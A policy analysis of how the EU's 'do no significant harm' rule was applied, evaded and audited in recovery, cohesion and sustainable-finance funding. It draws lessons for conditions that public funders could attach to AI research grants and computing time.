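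For the data centre, the milestone could be a signed construction contract that requires the raised server floor and the recycling of old servers. If the contractor builds the floor too low, the ministry can refuse to pay under the contract. If the ministry signs a contract without the clause, it misses the milestone and the Commission can withhold money from the government. But the guidance mostly describes putting such requirements in milestones and contracts as something governments could do. If the server promise appeared only on the form, the contractor would have no duty to keep it, and no payment would depend on it directly.

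This procedure assumes that the ministry knows what it is going to fund. If it wants to open a €200 million grant scheme for companies, it cannot fill in a form for applicants who have not yet applied. Council decisions dealt with this through an exclusion list, which the ministry had to copy into the eligibility rules of its call for projects. The standard list, with some exceptions, ruled out:

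- activities related to fossil fuels, including their use further down the line
- industrial activities in the EU's emissions trading system whose projected emissions are not below the relevant benchmark
- landfills, incinerators and plants for the mechanical and biological treatment of waste
- activities whose long-term waste disposal may harm the environment

The call also had to require compliance with EU and national environmental law. The milestone was then typically the publication of a call with these terms or the award of grants under them. A company that wants a grant for a new oil boiler can see at once that it is ineligible, and an official can check this from the application. A project not on the exclusion list gets much less scrutiny. It must be legal, but it may not be assessed for harm to all six objectives.

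The October 2023 revision kept the form and its questions. According to its Portuguese version, the European Commission's *Orientações técnicas sobre a aplicação do princípio de «não prejudicar significativamente»* (2023), it added rules for money that governments channel through InvestEU, an EU investment guarantee programme. The European Investment Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development could rely on their own environmental policies together with the programme's sustainability guidance. Other financial partners could use the exclusion list.

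A country could also assess individual applications. The Finnish Environment Institute developed methods for this under Finland's recovery programme, including for research and innovation projects. Such projects are the closest RRF equivalent to an AI research grant, where the funder knows the applicant's plan but not the result.

### Lighter versions of the rule

Cohesion policy, which pays for regional development, has a weaker form of DNSH. Under the European Commission's *Application of the “do no significant harm” principle under cohesion policy* (2021), governments assess "types of actions", such as support for public digital infrastructure, when they draw up a spending programme. In the programme template, which has no space for the assessment, the government selects one of four statements: that the actions are harmless by nature, that they have already passed under the RRF, that they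 pass under the RRF guidance, or that they pass under the country's own method. The government keeps the supporting documents unless the Commission requests them.

Officials then have to check that each project belongs to an approved type and obeys environmental law, but they don't have to assess it separately for significant harm. If the digital ministry applied for cohesion money, its data centre could pass because data centres in general had passed, regardless of the condition of the river beside it. Approving projects by type saves a lot of paperwork when projects of the same type are similar. AI training projects differ greatly in risk, so "training a language model" would be a poor category to approve in bulk.

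The European Commission wants to drop complex self-assessments for the 2028 to 2034 EU budget. Its *Commission concept paper on the ‘Do No Significant Harm’ (DNSH) guidance* (2026) proposes a single list of 18 activities that the EU could not fund unless an exception applied, including fossil fuel extraction, new airports, landfills and deep-sea mining. Projects in spending categories without a listed criterion would pass automatically. The consultation closed on 16 September, according to Interreg's *Commission launches targeted consultation on Do No Significant Harm principle* (2026), and the final guidance is due by 1 January 2027.

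Data centres are not on the list, so the ministry's project would probably need no DNSH assessment, except perhaps for its diesel generators. The list bars funding for fossil-fuel power generation. It exempts back-up generators in hospitals, waterworks and a few other services, but not in data centres. Whether the ban would apply to a generator inside a larger data-centre project depends on how the Commission links its criteria to spending categories.

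The European Commission also proposes exemptions for defence and security, crises, and cases of overriding public interest. Projects with both civilian and military uses would be exempt if the military purpose was credible and present from the start. Copying this exemption into an AI rule could be risky, because many of the most dangerous AI capabilities, such as finding flaws in software, also have military uses.

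The entry on deep-sea mining would suit AI better. Under the proposal, the EU could not fund such mining "until sufficient scientific evidence is available" to confirm that it poses no threat to marine ecosystems. The Commission took nearly the opposite approach to burning forest wood, for which it wrote no test because it lacked the evidence. An AI funder could apply the deep-sea mining rule to a dangerous and poorly understood capability.

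### Features that would work for other harms

Nothing in the form's basic design is specific to the environment. The list of objectives was the same for a motorway as for a nursing course, so a ministry could not choose a definition of harm to suit its project. An AI funder could put the same short list of harms to every applicant. It would have to decide whether to ask questions, as the RRF form did, or list banned activities, as the RRF's calls for projects did. Officials can check a list of banned activities more easily, but it covers only the dangers that its drafters thought of. Questions can reveal dangers that the drafters did not foresee, if the applicant answers honestly or the reviewer is good enough to notice them. Because AI is changing so fast, a funder would probably need both.

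The burden of proof was also on the applicant. If a government could not adequately justify its answer, the Commission could treat the measure as potentially harmful. In the nuclear case, the burden was on Austria, as the challenger. This difference matters most when the science is immature. If the applicant bears the burden, a laboratory that has run no tests cannot pass by pointing out that nobody has found evidence of harm. But the funding agency still needs staff who are willing and able to reject a weak justification, and many agencies lack the expertise.

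Finally, the test was pass or fail, and how well that works depends on what the funder has to refuse. Rejecting a whole national recovery plan over one incinerator would have been drastic, which helps explain why doubtful measures were negotiated. An agency could turn down one laboratory's request for computing time with little political difficulty. Refusing one of up to seven gigafactory consortia, after governments have spent a year arranging the money, would be much closer to rejecting a national plan.

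## How governments and applicants got round the rule

A government with a doubtful project rarely had to defy the DNSH rule openly. It could leave something out of the form, use an exception that legislators had already written, or read a vague rule generously. Evasion means keeping a project away from a test it might fail, while a lawful exception removes the test by public vote. Honest inconsistency happens when officials apply the same words in good faith and reach different answers. Outsiders often cannot easily tell whether a poor assessment was evasion or a mistake.

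Many of the detailed cases come from CEE Bankwatch Network, a network of environmental groups that campaigns on EU funds. Its *Lessons from the ground* (2023) describes members' experience in central and eastern Europe. *From theory to practice* (Thomson and Jost, 2024), written for the network, describes six cases. Thomson and Jost chose projects that looked likely to cause harm, so the six cases can show how the rule failed but not how often.

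### Calling an impact insignificant

Part 1 of the RRF form let a ministry skip the full assessment for an objective by stating that the impact on it was insignificant. Hungary did this for pollution in a scheme to finance geothermal drilling. Thomson and Jost found that its form mentioned only dust from construction. It left out groundwater, although the hot water from a geothermal well can contain toxic substances.

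This may have been an oversight. Hungary did carry out a full assessment for the water objective, and it required projects to put most of the extracted water back underground. But it allowed an exemption for technical or geological obstacles, which drillers are best placed to claim.

The academic study *Public authorities for transformative change* (Penca, 2023) examined the Commission's assessments of 24 national recovery plans. Governments declared every measure compliant, and the Commission agreed each time. For most measures, governments gave little or no explanation of their reasoning. For example, a German investment in electric private cars passed without any discussion of the mining of battery materials.

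Every measure passed partly because governments dropped most of the controversial ones during negotiations, reportedly including a large irrigation scheme in Bulgaria. The missing explanations are harder to excuse.

This route existed because the rule let applicants decide whether the full test applied. An AI funder would also have to choose whether to allow this, but with less information, because the model usually doesn't exist yet when the laboratory fills in the form.

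It would be safer for the funder to decide who needs the full test, using facts it can see, such as the field of research and the training data. Project size alone is a poor guide. The InvestEU guarantee programme exempts operations below €10 million from its full sustainability check, but CAN Europe (2026), a coalition of climate campaign groups, objects that a small investment in a wetland or a chemical plant can be very harmful. Similarly, a laboratory might need only a few computing hours to adapt an existing model to design toxins.

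### Pointing to other laws

Latvia planned to spend about €33 million of RRF money on flood protection. The original list covered nine pumping stations, 15 protective dams and five slow-flowing rivers to be dug out again. Engineers straightened these rivers decades ago, and many such rivers in Latvia have since regained bends and habitats that new digging would destroy.

In its assessment, the Ministry of Agriculture foresaw no harm to water or wildlife, partly because an environmental impact assessment would take place "if required by the national legislation". According to Thomson and Jost, however, the state-owned company in charge avoided such assessments where it could, for fear of missing the RRF's deadlines. This is the closest of the six cases to plain evasion, although it rests on the campaigners' understanding of the company's motives.

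The rule still had some effect. Environmental groups and the Commission objected, and Latvia removed all five rivers from its list. Changes across the whole list reduced the area the investment was supposed to protect from 59,000 hectares to about 15,400, and people living beside the five rivers still face the floods.

Under cohesion policy, authorities often treat a strategic environmental assessment as proof of DNSH compliance, according to CAN Europe. EU law requires these assessments for many public plans and programmes, but according to the Commission's explanatory note, they don't replace a DNSH assessment.

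Officials opened this route by accepting compliance with other laws as evidence that a project met the rule. They would be just as tempted to do this for AI, where it might be less useful. The EU's AI Act exempts models built solely for scientific research, which many grants and free computing hours support. A university could truthfully promise to comply with the Act even though the Act required nothing of it.

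### Choosing what to assess

An assessment's result often depended on how much of a project officials examined. Bulgaria assessed its main road projects as a group, as cohesion policy allows. Its officials argued that new roads would cut greenhouse gas emissions by removing bottlenecks, but they gave no data, and in its own energy and climate plan the government expected road transport to keep growing. Thomson and Jost report that the Commission approved the programme without changes.

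A Polish case was worse because the danger was more specific. The state water company, Wody Polskie, wants to fill old opencast mines in Eastern Wielkopolska with water from the Warta river. Its planning documents provide for taking water even when the river is low, as it is near Konin for about two-thirds of the year. This could harm protected species and leave waterworks short of water.

The region's DNSH assessment covered its whole plan for moving away from coal in four pages and did not mention the risk of drawing water from the river. The promoters called the water scheme, which has about 25 linked works, a single project. As a programme, it would have needed a strategic environmental assessment. Campaigners on the committee that monitors the region's EU funds noticed it was missing, and the scheme became ineligible until the promoters corrected the error. DNSH helped as a supporting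 argument, but the screening did not catch the problem.

Officials can also make a project look harmless by assessing only a small part of it. Rail Baltica is a planned 870-kilometre railway through Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Estonia used €31 million of RRF money for several of the railway's viaducts, and consultants assessed only those. They followed the Commission's guidance, fully assessed four of the six environmental objectives, and found no significant harm from the viaducts. But Thomson and Jost say the whole project requires clearing 860 hectares of forest in the coming years.

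It is not clear that Estonia evaded the rule. The consultants answered the question on the form, and the government published their work. Thomson and Jost considered the consultants independent, although one of the firms had published a climate study jointly with Rail Baltica in 2019. The larger problem was that the rule applied only to what EU money paid for, in this case several viaducts, which are of no use without the railway.

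At other times governments benefited when the assessment counted helpful measures outside the project. Romania could fund new trans-European roads if it compensated with new forest and many more charging points for electric cars, according to *Taking into account the taxonomy*, an article from the European Institute of Public Administration. The assessment in Estonia, by contrast, left out the harmful railway.

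An AI funder would also have to choose what to assess. It might approve projects in bulk, or it might assess too small a part of one. For example, a company could request public computing time only to clean data or run tests, then train the model on private machines. The publicly funded work would be harmless even though the model could be dangerous. A funder could prevent this by assessing the finished model whenever public money pays for a substantial part of it, but companies with mostly private funding would probably resist.

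### Forms that nobody checked or published

Czechia ran an RRF scheme to modernise district heating. Each applicant had to complete a DNSH sheet and declare that its project met the conditions. According to Thomson and Jost, who asked the official responsible, nobody evaluated the sheets before the government awarded the grants.

The government planned to check the declarations later and could demand its money back from a company that had made a false one. But one condition gave companies until 2030 to modernise the plants that supply the heat, so officials cannot fully check compliance until then, but the EU's RRF payments to governments end in 2026. Nobody knows whether any applicant lied, because no one has compiled the answers.

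The Czech authorities said they could not publish the completed sheets in full because they contained business secrets. Hungary also kept its RRF assessments private. When campaigners asked for the assessment of each measure at a meeting in April 2024, officials replied that these were preparatory documents and they were not sure they could release them. The Commission's representatives said it was up to the Hungarian authority to decide.

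Secrecy mattered more because official checks were weak. Estonia and Latvia put their assessments online, which gave outsiders specific claims to dispute. In Bulgaria, campaigners learned what officials had argued about roads only because a member of the monitoring committee requested the document.

The RRF Regulation did not require authorities to publish the forms. Thomson and Jost argue that withholding them breaches the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. The convention would not help much with AI, because a test of whether a model can write malware is not environmental information.

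AI funders would face the same two choices, whether to read applicants' forms and whether to publish them, and would be more tempted to do neither. An agency that gives free computing hours to hundreds of start-ups has little time to read their forms, and the applicants have trade secrets to protect. Some findings could also be dangerous to publish, such as the exact instructions that made a model explain how to produce a toxin. A reasonable compromise would be to publish which tests the developer ran and whether the model passed, and to show the details only to a few independent reviewers. The agency would also have to read the forms before releasing the hours.

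### Different readings of the same rule

Much of the variation between countries probably came from practical difficulties rather than bad faith. The Commission published its guidance only two months before the deadline for national plans, as Penca points out, and the ministries that wrote the plans usually specialised in economics or finance. According to a paper published by the European Commission, Finland developed a detailed method, while Portugal, Italy and Belgium took a more practical approach. The paper also notes that countries differ in administrative capacity. In Poland, according to CAN Europe, a task force on DNSH blamed arbitrary variation in assessments on unclear guidance, poor coordination and too little training.

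The Commission's staff were not consistent either. When judging how much the plans did for the green transition, they criticised Bulgaria, Czechia, Finland and Portugal, but did not consistently criticise Estonia, Germany and Slovenia, which had planned few or no measures for biodiversity. Penca suspects that the difference was due to the opinions of individual evaluators.

Funds also applied the rule differently. *The implementation of the 'Do No Significant Harm' principle*, by the Joint Research Centre, compared six EU instruments. All six drew on the same legal definition, but they differed in their checklists, how they assessed projects and whether failing DNSH made a project ineligible. De Bellis, a legal scholar, warns in *The different forms and content of 'Do No Significant Harm'* that such differences could threaten the rule of law in the EU.

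CAN Europe calls the differences in how the rule was applied "salami-slicing", meaning that governments negotiated one small concession after another until little of the principle was left. This is plausible for the differences between funds, since somebody had to decide that cohesion policy would not assess individual projects. It is less convincing where two officials in different countries, with hardly any training, used the same form differently.

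A laboratory that draws on several streams of public AI money would face the same problem. If each funder wrote its own definition of serious harm, the same model could pass one funder's test and fail another's. A shared definition would help, but reviewers would also need shared examples of passes and failures, because officials using the same RRF form still reached different answers.

### The exemption for gas and oil

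After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several governments wanted new gas terminals and pipelines so they could stop buying Russian gas, but these projects were likely to fail DNSH. The Commission first proposed exempting urgent energy-supply projects from the rule. The environmental group Bellona quoted and opposed the proposed text in its *Consultation response Recovery and Resilience Plans* (2022). The European Court of Auditors also warned that an exemption could undermine one of the recovery fund's main values, according to Bion's *European Court of Auditors points out shortcomings of REPowerEU strategy*.

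Legislators kept the exemption but narrowed it. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/435* (2023), it covers gas infrastructure that a country needs for immediate security of supply. Oil projects qualify only in a country that already had a special derogation from the EU's sanctions on Russian oil because of its dependence on crude oil and its location. The Commission has to confirm that each project meets four conditions:

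- The project is necessary and proportionate, considering cleaner feasible alternatives and the risk of locking the country into fossil fuels.
- The government has made satisfactory efforts to limit the environmental harm where feasible, and to make up for it through other measures.
- The project does not endanger the EU's climate targets for 2030 and 2050, "based on qualitative considerations".
- The government plans to have the project in operation by 31 December 2026.

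Exempted projects could make up at most 30% of the estimated cost of the REPowerEU chapter in a country's recovery plan. Governments also could not pay for them from the €20 billion that the EU had raised for these chapters by selling carbon allowances.

The cap and the source of the money are easy to check. The first three conditions leave much more to the Commission's judgment. Because of the urgency, legislators told it to consider cleaner alternatives only "within reasonable limits". The deadline applied only to the government's plan, so a project that ran late might still have qualified.

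Poland and Croatia both used REPowerEU money for gas. In November 2023, the Commission endorsed their revised plans, which included €1.2 billion for liquefied gas terminals and new pipelines, according to Bankwatch (2023). The largest project Bankwatch describes is a 250-kilometre pipeline in Poland, from Gdańsk to Gustorzyn, which costs €630 million. Croatia is expanding its terminal on the island of Krk. REScoop.eu, a federation of energy cooperatives, counts Croatia among a "very small minority" of countries that used REPowerEU money for fossil fuels, although it refers to several countries in another briefing.

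The €1.2 billion is under 2% of the two countries' combined recovery plans, worth almost €70 billion. But a pipeline can operate for decades, long after the emergency that justified it. Russia's share of EU gas imports fell from 45% in 2021 to 12% in 2025, according to Euronews' *EU's plan to gain independence from Russian energy faltering, auditors warn* (2026), but these figures do not show how much the exempted projects contributed.

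CAN Europe complains that the exemption let gas projects in the REPowerEU chapter escape DNSH, but not the same kind of project elsewhere in the national plan. This gave governments a reason to classify gas projects as emergency measures.

Legislators created this route openly, and they would almost certainly face pressure to do the same for AI. A government might argue that it urgently needs a European AI model to defend its networks and that safety tests would take too long. The REPowerEU exemption is a fairly good precedent for handling such requests, because it had a narrow purpose and someone other than the applicant decided whether it applied. Its spending cap would work badly for AI, though, because emissions from gas projects grow roughly with their size, while one cheap AI model could account for most of the danger in a whole funding programme.

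### The 2025 cut to the chemicals test

Legislators and officials can also weaken a rule by requiring applicants to check fewer things. In July 2025 the Commission simplified the Taxonomy's general DNSH test for chemicals. To get the green label for certain activities, a company must show under this test that they do not lead to the manufacture, sale or use of listed hazardous substances.

Previously, companies also had to screen for substances that manufacturers had themselves classified as hazardous under EU labelling law, without a binding EU decision. Arthur Cox's *EU Taxonomy simplification measures adopted* reports that the Commission removed this duty and clarified exemptions for some hazardous substances in electrical equipment and for authorised uses of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Commission expected the changes to substantially reduce the number of substances that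 companies must assess.

Dropping these substances was lawful and partly sensible. Manufacturers can classify the same substance differently, so a company's result could depend on whose label it read. But some of the dropped substances may be harmful, and EU regulators have not yet assessed them. The rule was weak because it based a legal test on private companies' own warnings.

AI funders could easily repeat this. If only models that their developers rate as "high risk" need an outside safety test, a careful developer that gives its model a high rating faces months of extra work that a careless developer with a similar model avoids. Developers would learn to rate their models lower, and the funder would no longer get honest ratings. Dropping the outside test, as the Commission did with self-classified chemicals, would remove the bad incentive but leave the dangerous models untested.

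### When fund managers wrote their own test

Under the RRF, governments judged their own projects but did not write the definition of harm. Investment funds had more freedom under the Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR), which governs what fund managers tell investors about sustainability. The SFDR defines a "sustainable investment" partly as one that does no significant harm to environmental or social objectives. This test is separate from Article 17 of the Taxonomy and has no common thresholds, so each manager had to decide what counted as significant.

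Suppose two fund managers assess the same cement company. The first excludes any company whose emissions exceed a fixed limit, and the cement company fails. The second excludes only the most polluting tenth of each industry, and the cement company passes because enough of its competitors pollute more. Both managers can follow their own methods honestly, but the second manager's "sustainable" fund can then hold a company that the first considers harmful.

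Supervisors first tried to fix this through better disclosure. In July 2023, ESMA, the EU's securities markets supervisor, launched a joint check with national regulators on fund managers' sustainability disclosures. In December 2023, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities proposed improving how funds explain their "do no significant harm" tests, according to EBA's *BSG Meeting* (2024), the minutes of a European Banking Authority stakeholder group.

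ESMA published the results in June 2025. Proskauer's *Sustainability under the microscope* reports that supervisors found both good and poor practice, and Elvinger Hoss' *Sustainable finance update (asset management)* (2025) reports that ESMA made recommendations to national regulators and fund managers. However well supervisors enforce disclosure, it only tells investors which test each manager used, and managers can still use different tests.

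The Commission went further on 20 November 2025 by proposing to delete both the definition of a sustainable investment and its DNSH test. Funds would instead fall into three categories, each with mandatory exclusions and a list of permitted investments, according to Morrison Foerster's *EU Sustainable Finance*. The aim was to end "misaligned interpretations" (CMS's *SFDR 2.0*). Lawyers at the time expected the new regime to start no earlier than the end of 2027 (National Law Review's *SFDR 2.0 Officially Launched by European Commission* (2025)). The Commission has since proposed similarly replacing self-assessment with a list for the next EU budget.

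AI funders would find it convenient to let applicants define harm, because the leading developers already have their own safety frameworks. Each company decides which capabilities are dangerous, where the threshold lies and how to test for it. A funder could require every applicant to follow the framework the applicant had written. Some companies would take this seriously, but others could set a threshold their model was never going to reach, or choose tests it was sure to pass. Even if all of them were honest, the funder could not compare their results.

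A fixed list like the one the Commission proposed for funds would solve the comparison problem, but it works less well for AI because a ban is harder to word. A ban on coal mining companies is clear, while a ban on models that help with cyberattacks would exclude many that also help to repair software. An AI funder would probably need a common threshold and a common test for each harm on its list, and it could not leave either to the applicants.

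## What the auditors found and what happened to the money

The European Court of Auditors can publish its findings and make recommendations, which the Commission can reject, but it can't fine a government or take money back. Its auditors looked at DNSH as part of wider reports on the RRF. They found that the Commission checked governments' promises fairly carefully before approving a plan, but had no reliable way to tell afterwards whether governments had kept them.

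### Promises that never became payment conditions

The European Court of Auditors' *The Commission's assessment of national recovery and resilience plans* (2022) examined 42 measures, seven each from Germany, Spain, France, Italy, Greece and Croatia. The auditors chose mainly the most expensive measures in fields such as transport, health and digital services, and followed the Commission's handling of them from the first drafts in October 2020 to June 2022. The Commission probably gave expensive measures the closest attention, so the sample may make its work look better than it was overall.

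By these standards the Commission did reasonably well. Its staff made sure that the forms covered the environmental objectives, asked for missing information and made several governments remove parts that the staff considered harmful. The Commission also worked fast. It approved Spain's final plan, which had 212 measures, 47 days after Spain submitted it on 30 April 2021, although the two sides had already discussed drafts.

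The auditors noted that governments might still use other money to build some of the projects they had taken out of their plans for EU money, and thought this contradicted the whole idea of DNSH. That seems a little harsh. A condition on EU money can only determine what the EU pays for, and a government that has to use its own budget may reconsider. But a similar condition for AI would be limited in the same way, because a company that is refused public computing time can often rent chips elsewhere.

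The forms also contained few numbers. Governments did not have to estimate the size of an impact, so the auditors found it hard to judge whether the promised remedies were enough. For example, if a ministry promises pumps that recycle its data centre's cooling water, nobody can tell whether the pumps are enough without knowing how much water the site uses.

Some measures passed DNSH only because the government promised to limit the harm. The auditors' most damaging finding was that the Commission did not consistently turn these promises into milestones or targets. Where it did not, the auditors concluded, there was "no legal basis to impose or follow-up their implementation", so a government could break its promise and still collect the money. The digital ministry could be paid for a data centre with a server floor below the flood level, as long as the milestone required only a working data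 centre.

The auditors recommended that the Commission ask for numerical estimates, write the necessary remedies into milestones and check them before paying. They published this in the summer of 2022, after the Commission had approved 25 of the 27 plans. The Commission had lost its best opportunity to add remedies, though it could still do so when governments revised their plans.

According to the European Court of Auditors' *Green transition* (2024), the Commission holds that governments are fully responsible for applying DNSH correctly. During implementation, the Commission verifies environmental safeguards only if they are part of a milestone or target. This division of labour is defensible, but it makes a missing milestone much more serious, because the Commission does not plan to check safeguards anywhere else.

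### Croatia did the full assessment and Greece did not

The 2024 audit covered the period from the start of the RRF in 2021 to February 2024. The auditors wanted to know whether the fund was helping Europe's green transition, so they chose measures that governments had presented as good for the climate. They visited Greece, Croatia, Portugal and Slovakia and examined six investments in each.

Croatia carried out a substantive DNSH assessment of all six of its measures. Greece used the simplified approach every time, and the Commission accepted this, although in its own guidance it described that approach as "unlikely" to suit measures in energy, transport, waste management and industry. The two countries' projects were fairly similar, as both samples included energy renovation of buildings, a finance scheme for companies and an investment in the energy system.

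One of the Greek projects was a pumped-storage hydropower plant, which pumps water uphill when electricity is plentiful and releases it through turbines when electricity is scarce. Such plants can store a lot of energy, but they also contribute to the loss of aquatic life. The European Court of Auditors found that the Greek authorities had neither assessed this harm nor identified any steps to reduce it. A full assessment would have included a question about the harm to aquatic life.

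This is good evidence that the Commission did not hold governments to the same standard. The inconsistency is harder to excuse than one between two ministries that never spoke to each other, because the Commission reviewed both countries' assessments. The comparison doesn't show that Greece's projects did more damage than Croatia's, since the auditors did not measure the effect on any river. Six measures per country is also a small sample.

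The auditors found a good example and a bad one in Portugal. A milestone for a new dam referred to the project's environmental impact assessment, so officials could check the assessment's requirements before the Commission paid. For a major public transport investment, Portugal skipped the full question on climate because the project counted as 100% support for the climate objective. Construction would inevitably cause large emissions, and nobody had worked out how long fewer car journeys would take to offset them. The guidance allowed this short cut, so the fault lay mostly with the guidance rather than with Portugal.

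The auditors complained that the only milestone for one part of a Slovak climate adaptation measure was for the government to select projects. The Commission would therefore pay without knowing whether the projects had been finished or had caused any harm.

The auditors asked the Commission to deal by June 2025 with the inconsistent use of the simplified approach. By then most of the forms were about four years old and governments had 14 months left to finish their projects, so the recommendation was probably more useful for later funds than for the RRF.

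Stricter assessment can also slow spending. Officials in the four countries told the auditors that DNSH was difficult to apply because it was complex and new. In another report, on why governments were slow to spend the money, the European Court of Auditors (2024) listed uncertainty about DNSH among the most common causes of delay. The European Commission (2024) replied that it had issued clear and timely guidance, including technical guidance on DNSH, though ministries received the DNSH guidance only two months before their plans were due.

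### Whether anyone could have found a breach

When a government asks for an instalment, Commission staff mostly check documents. Romania's second request, in December 2022, covered 51 milestones and targets, and the government sent laws, contracts and official lists as proof. According to the European Commission's *Positive preliminary assessment of the satisfactory fulfilment of milestones and targets* (2023), staff also examined 60 files for each of three targets that involved many beneficiaries.

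A random sample of 60 files usually catches common problems but often misses rare ones. If 5% of the files in a large scheme are faulty, the sample includes at least one of them about 95% of the time, because 0.95 to the power of 60 is about 0.05. If only 1% are faulty, it misses all of them 55% of the time. Sampling this way is a sensible check that a government renovated the number of schools it reported, since a few bad files hardly change the total. But it would probably miss a single project that poisons a river, and the funder of an AI programme would be looking for that kind of rare case.

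The European Court of Auditors checks the Commission's payments afterwards. In 2024 the Commission made 28 grant payments from the RRF, worth €59.9 billion, and the auditors found that six of them did not comply with the fund's rules and conditions, according to their press release on Presseportal. But RRF payments did not depend on whether the spending complied with EU and national rules in general, so there was a lot the auditors could not check.

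In the rest of the EU budget, auditors can trace money to a project and check whether it was eligible for EU funding, and ineligible projects are among the errors they find most often. They estimated an error rate of 3.6% for 2024, or about €6 billion (Wahl 2025, *ECA Report for 2024 Financial Year*). For the RRF, they could mainly check whether governments had reached their milestones. DNSH was one of the fund's own conditions, so a breach should in principle have counted as an error, but many DNSH commitments were too vague for an auditor to test.

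In February 2026, the auditors published a report on fraud controls at the Commission and in Denmark, Spain, Italy and Romania. They criticised the Commission's limited verification work, weak detection by member states and incomplete data on fraud, according to eucrim's *Spotlight ECA*. This is only indirect evidence about DNSH checks, because a careless DNSH form isn't fraud. Still, fraud leaves invoices and bank transfers behind, and authorities that struggle to detect it are unlikely to be better at spotting a false statement about groundwater on a DNSH form.

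The European Court of Auditors' *RRF traceability and transparency* (2026) examined ten member states. Eight systematically collected data on how RRF money was used, though the Netherlands and Spain left out actual costs. France and Germany retrieved the data only on request. An auditor with legal powers could therefore usually find out who had built something, but it might take some time.

Members of the public could find out much less. Governments had to publish lists of only the 100 largest final recipients. Public bodies made up more than half of the names and received over 80% of the money, because a ministry that hires a contractor counts as the final recipient. Among the sampled countries, the auditors singled out only Bulgaria for publishing the amounts it paid to contractors. A campaigner investigating a polluted river usually couldn't use these lists to find out which firm had received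 EU money.

The Commission defended the RRF as an effective tool with robust transparency safeguards (Dell'Omodarme, 2026). The Commission and the auditors disagree partly about what needs to be transparent. The auditors accepted that the Commission's detailed published assessments of milestones were adequate, but they also wanted to know what the money had bought and for how much. Their May 2025 review had already criticised the RRF for tracking progress in implementation more closely than performance.

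### What a breach would have cost a government

When the auditors examined the first plans, the Commission had no method for reducing a payment if a government reached only some of its milestones. It published one in February 2023, in an annex to the European Commission's *Recovery and Resilience Facility* (2023). The calculation starts with the total value of a plan divided by its number of milestones and targets. In the Commission's example, a €40 billion plan with 175 of them gives a "unit value" of €229 million. The Commission then multiplies this by a coefficient:

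- 5 for the entry into force of a reform, or the last step of a reform that needs no law
- 2 for a milestone or target of a very large investment (over 10% of the grants or loans) that has five or fewer of them
- 0.5 for a very small investment (0.1% or less), an intermediate milestone of an investment, or a minor step in a reform
- 1 for any other milestone or target of an investment

Officials can adjust the result. If a government renovates 900 homes instead of 1,000, officials suspend only the share for the missing 100. They suspend more if the investment was of major importance to the plan's original approval. The total suspended can't exceed the instalment, unless a government fails a milestone for its own audit and control system, in which case the Commission suspends the whole instalment and all later ones.

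The Commission added that measures in breach of DNSH are not eligible for RRF money. It would therefore treat their milestones and targets as unfulfilled and use the same method to work out the suspension. So there was a sanction, and it could be severe. Suppose the €60 million data centre fails one final milestone. The plan sizes and milestone counts that the European Court of Auditors recorded in 2022 give a rough idea of the cost in six countries:

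| Country | Plan (€ billion) | Milestones and targets | Average value (€ million) | Suspension for the data centre (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatia | 6.3 | 372 | 17 | 17 |
| Spain | 69.5 | 416 | 167 | 84 |
| Greece | 30.5 | 331 | 92 | 92 |
| Italy | 191.5 | 527 | 363 | 182 |
| Germany | 25.6 | 129 | 198 | 198 |
| France | 39.4 | 175 | 225 | 225 |

In Spain and Italy the data centre would be small enough for the coefficient of 0.5. France would lose about 13 times as much as Croatia for the same low server floor, because France agreed on fewer and larger milestones. The real sums would differ somewhat, partly because the Commission calculates separate values for grants and loans, but the pattern would remain.

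The method also penalises small projects much more heavily than large ones, relative to their price. In the Commission's €40 billion plan, the government would lose €229 million over the data centre, almost four times its price. On a €5 billion railway with four milestones, it would lose €457 million for each one failed, so failing all four would cost it about €1.8 billion, or 37% of the price. A government planning a harmful railway might reasonably take that risk. Proportionally heavier penalties for cheap projects could suit AI, but the RRF penalty fell on the government, and a laboratory might not care much about its ministry's losses.

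This sanction is hard to apply to the broken promises that worried the auditors. If a remedy is written into a milestone, the Commission only has to show that the government didn't deliver it, but if the remedy appears only on the form, the Commission has to find that the measure itself does significant harm, and Article 17 sets no thresholds for that. A low server floor clearly breaks a promise, but whether it does significant harm to climate adaptation is debatable. The Commission would have to notice the floor, win the argument and then defend a suspension several times larger than the project.

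### When a government undoes a milestone

A government could also reach a milestone, collect the money and then undo what it had done. The auditors had asked the European Commission to set out how it would handle this, and the Commission did so in *Reversal of Milestones and Targets under the Recovery and Resilience Facility* (September 2023).

If a government repeals a law it was paid to pass, none of its further milestones counts as fulfilled until the government or the Commission has dealt with the reversal. The Commission gives the government one month to explain. Using the same method as before, it then suspends part of the next payment equal to the value of the reversed milestone, and can pay the rest. If the government does nothing for six months, it loses the suspended amount for good.

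The Commission counts a reversal only if the state is responsible for it, so a flood destroying a bridge or a subsidised company going bankrupt doesn't count. A court ruling that strikes down a law does count, because courts are part of the state. The government then has to pass a new law that meets the milestone.

The important exception for DNSH is that a change is not a reversal if the project still meets the milestone's requirements. Suppose the data centre opens with water-recycling pumps and the operator later removes them to save money. The government may have to answer for the change if the milestone mentioned the pumps. But if they appeared only on the form, removing them is not a reversal, and the Commission can't withhold money on this ground.

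If a later audit shows that the ministry's proof was incorrect, the Commission treats the milestone as never met and recovers the money. A ministry that submitted a misleading certificate for the pumps would therefore be worse off than one that never had to mention them.

The reversal rule also works only while the European Commission has a future payment to deduct from. Governments had to complete their milestones by 31 August 2026, as the Commission reminded them in its guidance on the final phase, and RRF payments end this year. The Czech companies modernising their heating plants have until 2030 to finish, long after the last payment.

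### The payments that the Commission did cut

The Commission did withhold money, sometimes large sums. In December 2023 it suspended €810 million from Portugal over two reforms, one to the health sector and one to the regulated professions. Portugal had failed only three of 47 milestones and targets, but reforms can carry the highest coefficient when the Commission calculates a suspension. The government took further action within six months, and the Commission paid the remaining €714 million, according to EU Reporter (2024).

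In December 2025 the European Commission suspended €152.9 million from Bulgaria because the country's anti-corruption commission was not working as agreed and the country lacked rules to hold its prosecutor general to account, according to Novinite's *EU Withholds €152 Million from Bulgaria's Recovery Plan* (2025). A later payment to Bulgaria was also partial because the country lacked a law on water supply and sewerage, according to The Brussels Times' *EU holds back funds over Bulgaria's unfulfilled milestones amid reform demands*. Romania permanently lost about €195 million over the governance of state-owned energy and transport companies, going by the figures in Romania Insider's *EC withholds EUR 459 mln under Romania's third Resilience Facility disbursement request*.

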